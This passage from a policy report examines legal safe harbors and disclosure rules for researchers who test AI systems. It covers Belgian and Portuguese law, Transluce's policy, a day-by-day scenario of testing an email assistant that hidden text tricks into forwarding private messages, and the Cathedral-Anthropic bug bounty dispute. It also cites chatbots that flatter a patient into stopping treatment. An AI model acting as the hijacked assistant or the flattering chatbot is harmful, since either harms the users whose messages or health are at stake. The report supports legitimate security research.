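| First report | Within 24 hours | Immediately |
| Recipients | The responsible organization and the national response team | The system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, among others |
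| Special limit | No publication without the response team's agreement | Deletion of data within ten days after the fix |

Both laws would suit the case of the email assistant that forwards private messages when it reads hidden text. The assistant has a security weakness, the researcher can demonstrate it on test accounts, and it is obvious which organization to notify. Portugal's ban on social engineering could be read to cover the hidden text, which works by misleading the assistant. The ban is presumably about deceiving people, but a Portuguese researcher would want that confirmed before relying on it.

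Behavioral flaws fit much less well. The NIS 2 Directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines "cyber threat" broadly enough to include events that harm a system's users or other people, so a universal jailbreak arguably qualifies. But a chatbot can flatter a patient into stopping treatment, or a hiring model can rank women lower than men, without anyone exploiting anything. A researcher who studies these problems probably can't count on either law.

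This gap may matter less than it appears, because asking a chatbot ordinary questions from a valid account is unlikely to count as illegal access. A researcher who studies chatbot flattery mainly risks losing the account or being sued for breach of contract, and an exemption from hacking offenses wouldn't prevent either. To protect that work, a legislature would have to restrict what companies can put in their terms of service or how they can enforce them.

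National laws also don't protect researchers from claims under another country's law. A researcher in Brussels who tests a chatbot hosted on servers in California could satisfy every Belgian condition and still face a claim under US law.

The ten US state AI bills that disclose.io reviewed contain no exemption like Belgium's or Portugal's. Even Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack doesn't prevent a developer from treating an authorized test as misuse. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* proposes adding a sentence to each bill stating that the bill does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test. A developer's lawyers could cite that sentence if an auditor asked why the company allowed requests related to such research, but it would not give the researcher a defense in court.

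### When developers lose advance notice

Transluce's policy allows it to publish without first warning a developer if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy that offers a safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or evaluators.

Sending a report tells the developer who did the testing and how, and gives it time to threaten a lawsuit or demand silence before anyone else knows about the flaw. Reporting to the developer first is less risky for the evaluator if the developer has promised not to sue. Without that promise, the evaluator may be safer once the findings are public, although publishing doesn't remove legal liability.

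The rule also gives developers an incentive to publish a safe harbor and honor it, since those that do can keep Transluce's usual notice of up to 60 days for security vulnerabilities. Only about a fifth of AI vendors seem to offer a safe harbor, so many could lose their notice if other evaluators adopted the same rule.

But the developer's users would suffer much of the harm. If Transluce published a working attack on an email assistant without warning the developer, attackers could read customers' messages while the developer was still looking for the cause. Transluce says only that it *may* withhold notice, and it can also keep dangerous details private. It could therefore publish a general warning and give the technical details to a coordinator, who could pass them to the developer without exposing Transluce to direct pressure.

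The incentive is also weak for behavioral flaws, because Transluce doesn't guarantee anyone notice of them. A developer that worries more about reports of flattery than reports of security flaws gains little certainty by adding a safe harbor.

An evaluator in Belgium would face a further problem if its testing would otherwise be a crime, because the legal exemption requires it to notify the responsible organization within 24 hours. If it refused to notify a hostile company, it would lose that protection. Belgian law instead deals with hostile companies by involving the national response team from the start.

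### From first test to publication

Suppose a researcher in the United States wants to test an email assistant. The developer has adopted HackerOne's AI text, lists the assistant in its program and asks reporters to wait 90 days before publishing. The assistant also connects to another company's calendar service. The researcher starts testing on day 1 and reports on day 4.

| Step | What the researcher must do | Protection gained | What remains exposed |
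|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Check that the assistant is listed, save a dated copy of the policy and ask about anything unclear | Evidence for a later dispute with the developer | No firm promise yet, because the text covers research that someone reports |
| Days 1–3, testing | Attack only their own accounts, avoid the calendar service and log every attempt | The Justice Department's policy makes federal charges unlikely | Account suspension, state prosecutors and a lawsuit if no report follows |
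| Day 3, a stranger's message appears | Stop, note what happened and avoid reading or copying more | Evidence for the developer and prosecutors that the testing was designed to avoid harm | Privacy law and claims by the stranger |
| Day 4, report | Describe all the testing, including failures and the stranger's message | The developer's promises not to sue or report the researcher | A dispute over good faith, and account suspension |
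| Days 4–94, waiting | Keep the details private and contact a coordinator if nobody replies | Compliance with the developer's rules and stronger evidence of good faith | Requests for more time, and other companies |
| Day 94, publication | Remove personal data and withhold the working text if the fix is incomplete | Under HackerOne's guide, the developer should not withdraw protection afterward | State prosecutors, the calendar company, foreign law and future access to the developer's models |

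The most uncertain period is between the first test and the report. The developer's filters may detect the hidden text on day 2 and suspend the account before the researcher has written the report. Under the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, the researcher could appeal and expect to get the account back. With HackerOne's text alone, the researcher can only cite the waived terms and ask the company to restore it.

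Deleting the stranger's message protects the stranger, but the developer might then claim that the researcher had read much more. The researcher could delete the message but record the time, the account and the type of data, and ask the developer to preserve its logs. This follows the duty to delete copies and still leaves a way to check the researcher's version of events later.

If the researcher were in Belgium, they would have to send the short notice within 24 hours of discovering the potential vulnerability, possibly before day 4. The national response team would also receive the reports, and the researcher would need its agreement to publish on day 94. In return, the researcher would have a statutory defense to Belgian hacking charges that didn't depend on the developer's view of the case.

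The protections would also change if the researcher found that the assistant flattered its users. HackerOne's text would still apply, because it covers unintended outcomes, but the Justice Department's policy and the Belgian law would be much less certain to apply. A 90-day wait would be harder to justify, because there would be no attacker to stop from exploiting the flaw.

### Could malicious users hide behind a safe harbor?

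If a developer catches a criminal asking a chatbot for help with an attack, the criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that their legal safe harbor depends on what the person did, which investigators can examine afterward. Someone who used the answers to attack a hospital, or never reported the flaw, would not meet its conditions. The safe harbor also waives only the developer's claims, so the police could still investigate. The threat of a contract lawsuit was probably never what deterred serious criminals.

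This reply is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions. A person seeking help with a weapon benefits from every extra day of access, and a later finding of bad faith can't undo the help already given. If a developer stopped suspending anyone who mentioned research, attackers could easily keep their access by claiming to be researchers.

An appeals process avoids this, but it takes staff time. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts in a month for attempted jailbreaks, and 50 belong to researchers. If all 50 appeal, along with one in ten of the other users, reviewers have to read 1,045 appeals to find the 50, which takes about 350 hours at 20 minutes each. Registering research in advance would reduce the number of appeals, because reviewers could check suspended accounts against the registered plans.

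Advance approval tends to favor people at established institutions. disclose.io notes that New York's new AI law exempts accredited universities doing academic research from developers' duties, but not independent researchers, and that draft federal guidance refers to "verified organizations". disclose.io wants developers to publish what "vetted" means so that a person working alone can qualify. A nurse who wants to test medical answers, for example, might qualify by submitting a short research plan, confirming their identity and accepting a limit on the number of prompts. More dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, would justify much stricter checks.

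### Conditions that become a gag

A company that offers legal protection only to researchers who stay silent can use that protection to suppress criticism. Belgium's law carries a version of this risk because a researcher needs agreement from a public response team before publishing. The team has less reason than a developer to hide an embarrassing flaw, but it might still be slow or cautious. The open-ended non-disclosure agreements in some jailbreak bounties carry a greater risk because the developer decides whether the researcher can publish.

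It is reasonable for researchers to wait before publishing, since a safe harbor that protected immediate publication of every working attack would leave users exposed. The 2024 proposal sets the length of the wait in advance, so a company could not extend it simply by delaying its fix. Researchers would also keep details private if publishing them was illegal.

A safe harbor could also protect testing separately from publication. Suppose a researcher tests carefully, reports on the same day and then publishes ten days early because the developer has stopped replying. The developer may have a fair complaint about the timing, but it should not be able to treat the original test as hacking, since publishing early doesn't change how the test was done. Losing the reward, or early access to future models, would be a more proportionate penalty. The researcher could still be responsible for any harm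 the publication caused.

For behavioral flaws, giving the developer a short period to comment would usually be enough to keep protection.

### Who decides whether research was in good faith

The company that promises legal protection often decides whether a researcher has met the conditions for it, as Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to do in 2024. Longpre and colleagues considered this the most important thing to change.

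Under HackerOne's guide, the two sides should try to agree, and look to common best practices if they can't. This is fairer, but the guide doesn't name anyone to decide. A court could eventually decide, but by then the researcher would already have paid for a lawyer. The independent panels that Cattell and colleagues proposed for disputed flaws could also hear disputes about good faith, if companies agreed in advance to accept their decisions.

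A dispute in October 2026 shows how difficult such a decision can be, although it concerned Anthropic's business systems rather than the behavior of its models. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE office, used AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug bounty. It said the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. In *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Yildirim (2026) reports that the agents got in through flaws in business software from other companies.

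Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the researchers had not reached users' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. But it accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

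Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of The Washington Post's reporting. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's invitation. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

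Stamos's opinion supports the value of the findings but doesn't show whether Cathedral followed the rules, since a researcher can discover a serious flaw and still collect more data than necessary or leave something out of the report. Anthropic may be right about the rules and still have a reason to play down an embarrassing intrusion, and Cathedral sells AI security tools and gains from publicity. HackerOne's definition allows mixed motives because it requires only that researchers use the results *primarily* to promote security or safety.

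Anthropic presumably has logs of at least some of what the agents opened, and Cathedral presumably has logs of the instructions it gave them. A neutral reviewer could compare both with the report Cathedral submitted. The public accounts include no such comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing activity was serious, trivial or a misunderstanding.

AI agents may make these disputes more common. An agent can take thousands of steps overnight, and the person who started it may not know about all of them. A bounty program could require complete, automatically recorded logs and give researchers a few days to correct an honest omission before they lose protection.

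### Companies that made no promise

Cathedral's route into Anthropic also shows why one company's permission may not be enough. Anthropic could permit testing of its own systems, but not of its suppliers' software. HackerOne's text states that a company can't authorize research on other companies' AI systems and that its promise doesn't bind them.

AI products often connect to services that the developer doesn't own. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, invites some tests of how its agents work with outside tools, but requires those tests to comply with the terms of every third party involved. A researcher may therefore have OpenAI's permission and still be unable to run the test, because the provider of a connected calendar service prohibits it.

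If a third party sues the researcher, the developer's promise to make the researcher's good faith known is useful as evidence. But the promise doesn't pay for a lawyer, and the third party can still argue that it never gave permission.

GitHub has a stronger arrangement for reports that affect other companies. Before passing on any details, it tells the researcher and gets the other company to commit to not taking legal action. It shares the researcher's name or contact details only with their written permission. An AI developer could do the same with the calendar service, which would have a reason to agree because it wants the report.

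The arrangement works only if the third party accepts the terms. If it refuses, GitHub withholds the details under its policy, and the third party's customers stay exposed to a flaw that it might have fixed. The researcher could then ask a coordinator to report the flaw without naming anyone. The third party would learn of the flaw and find it harder to identify the researcher, but it would still have made no promise not to sue.
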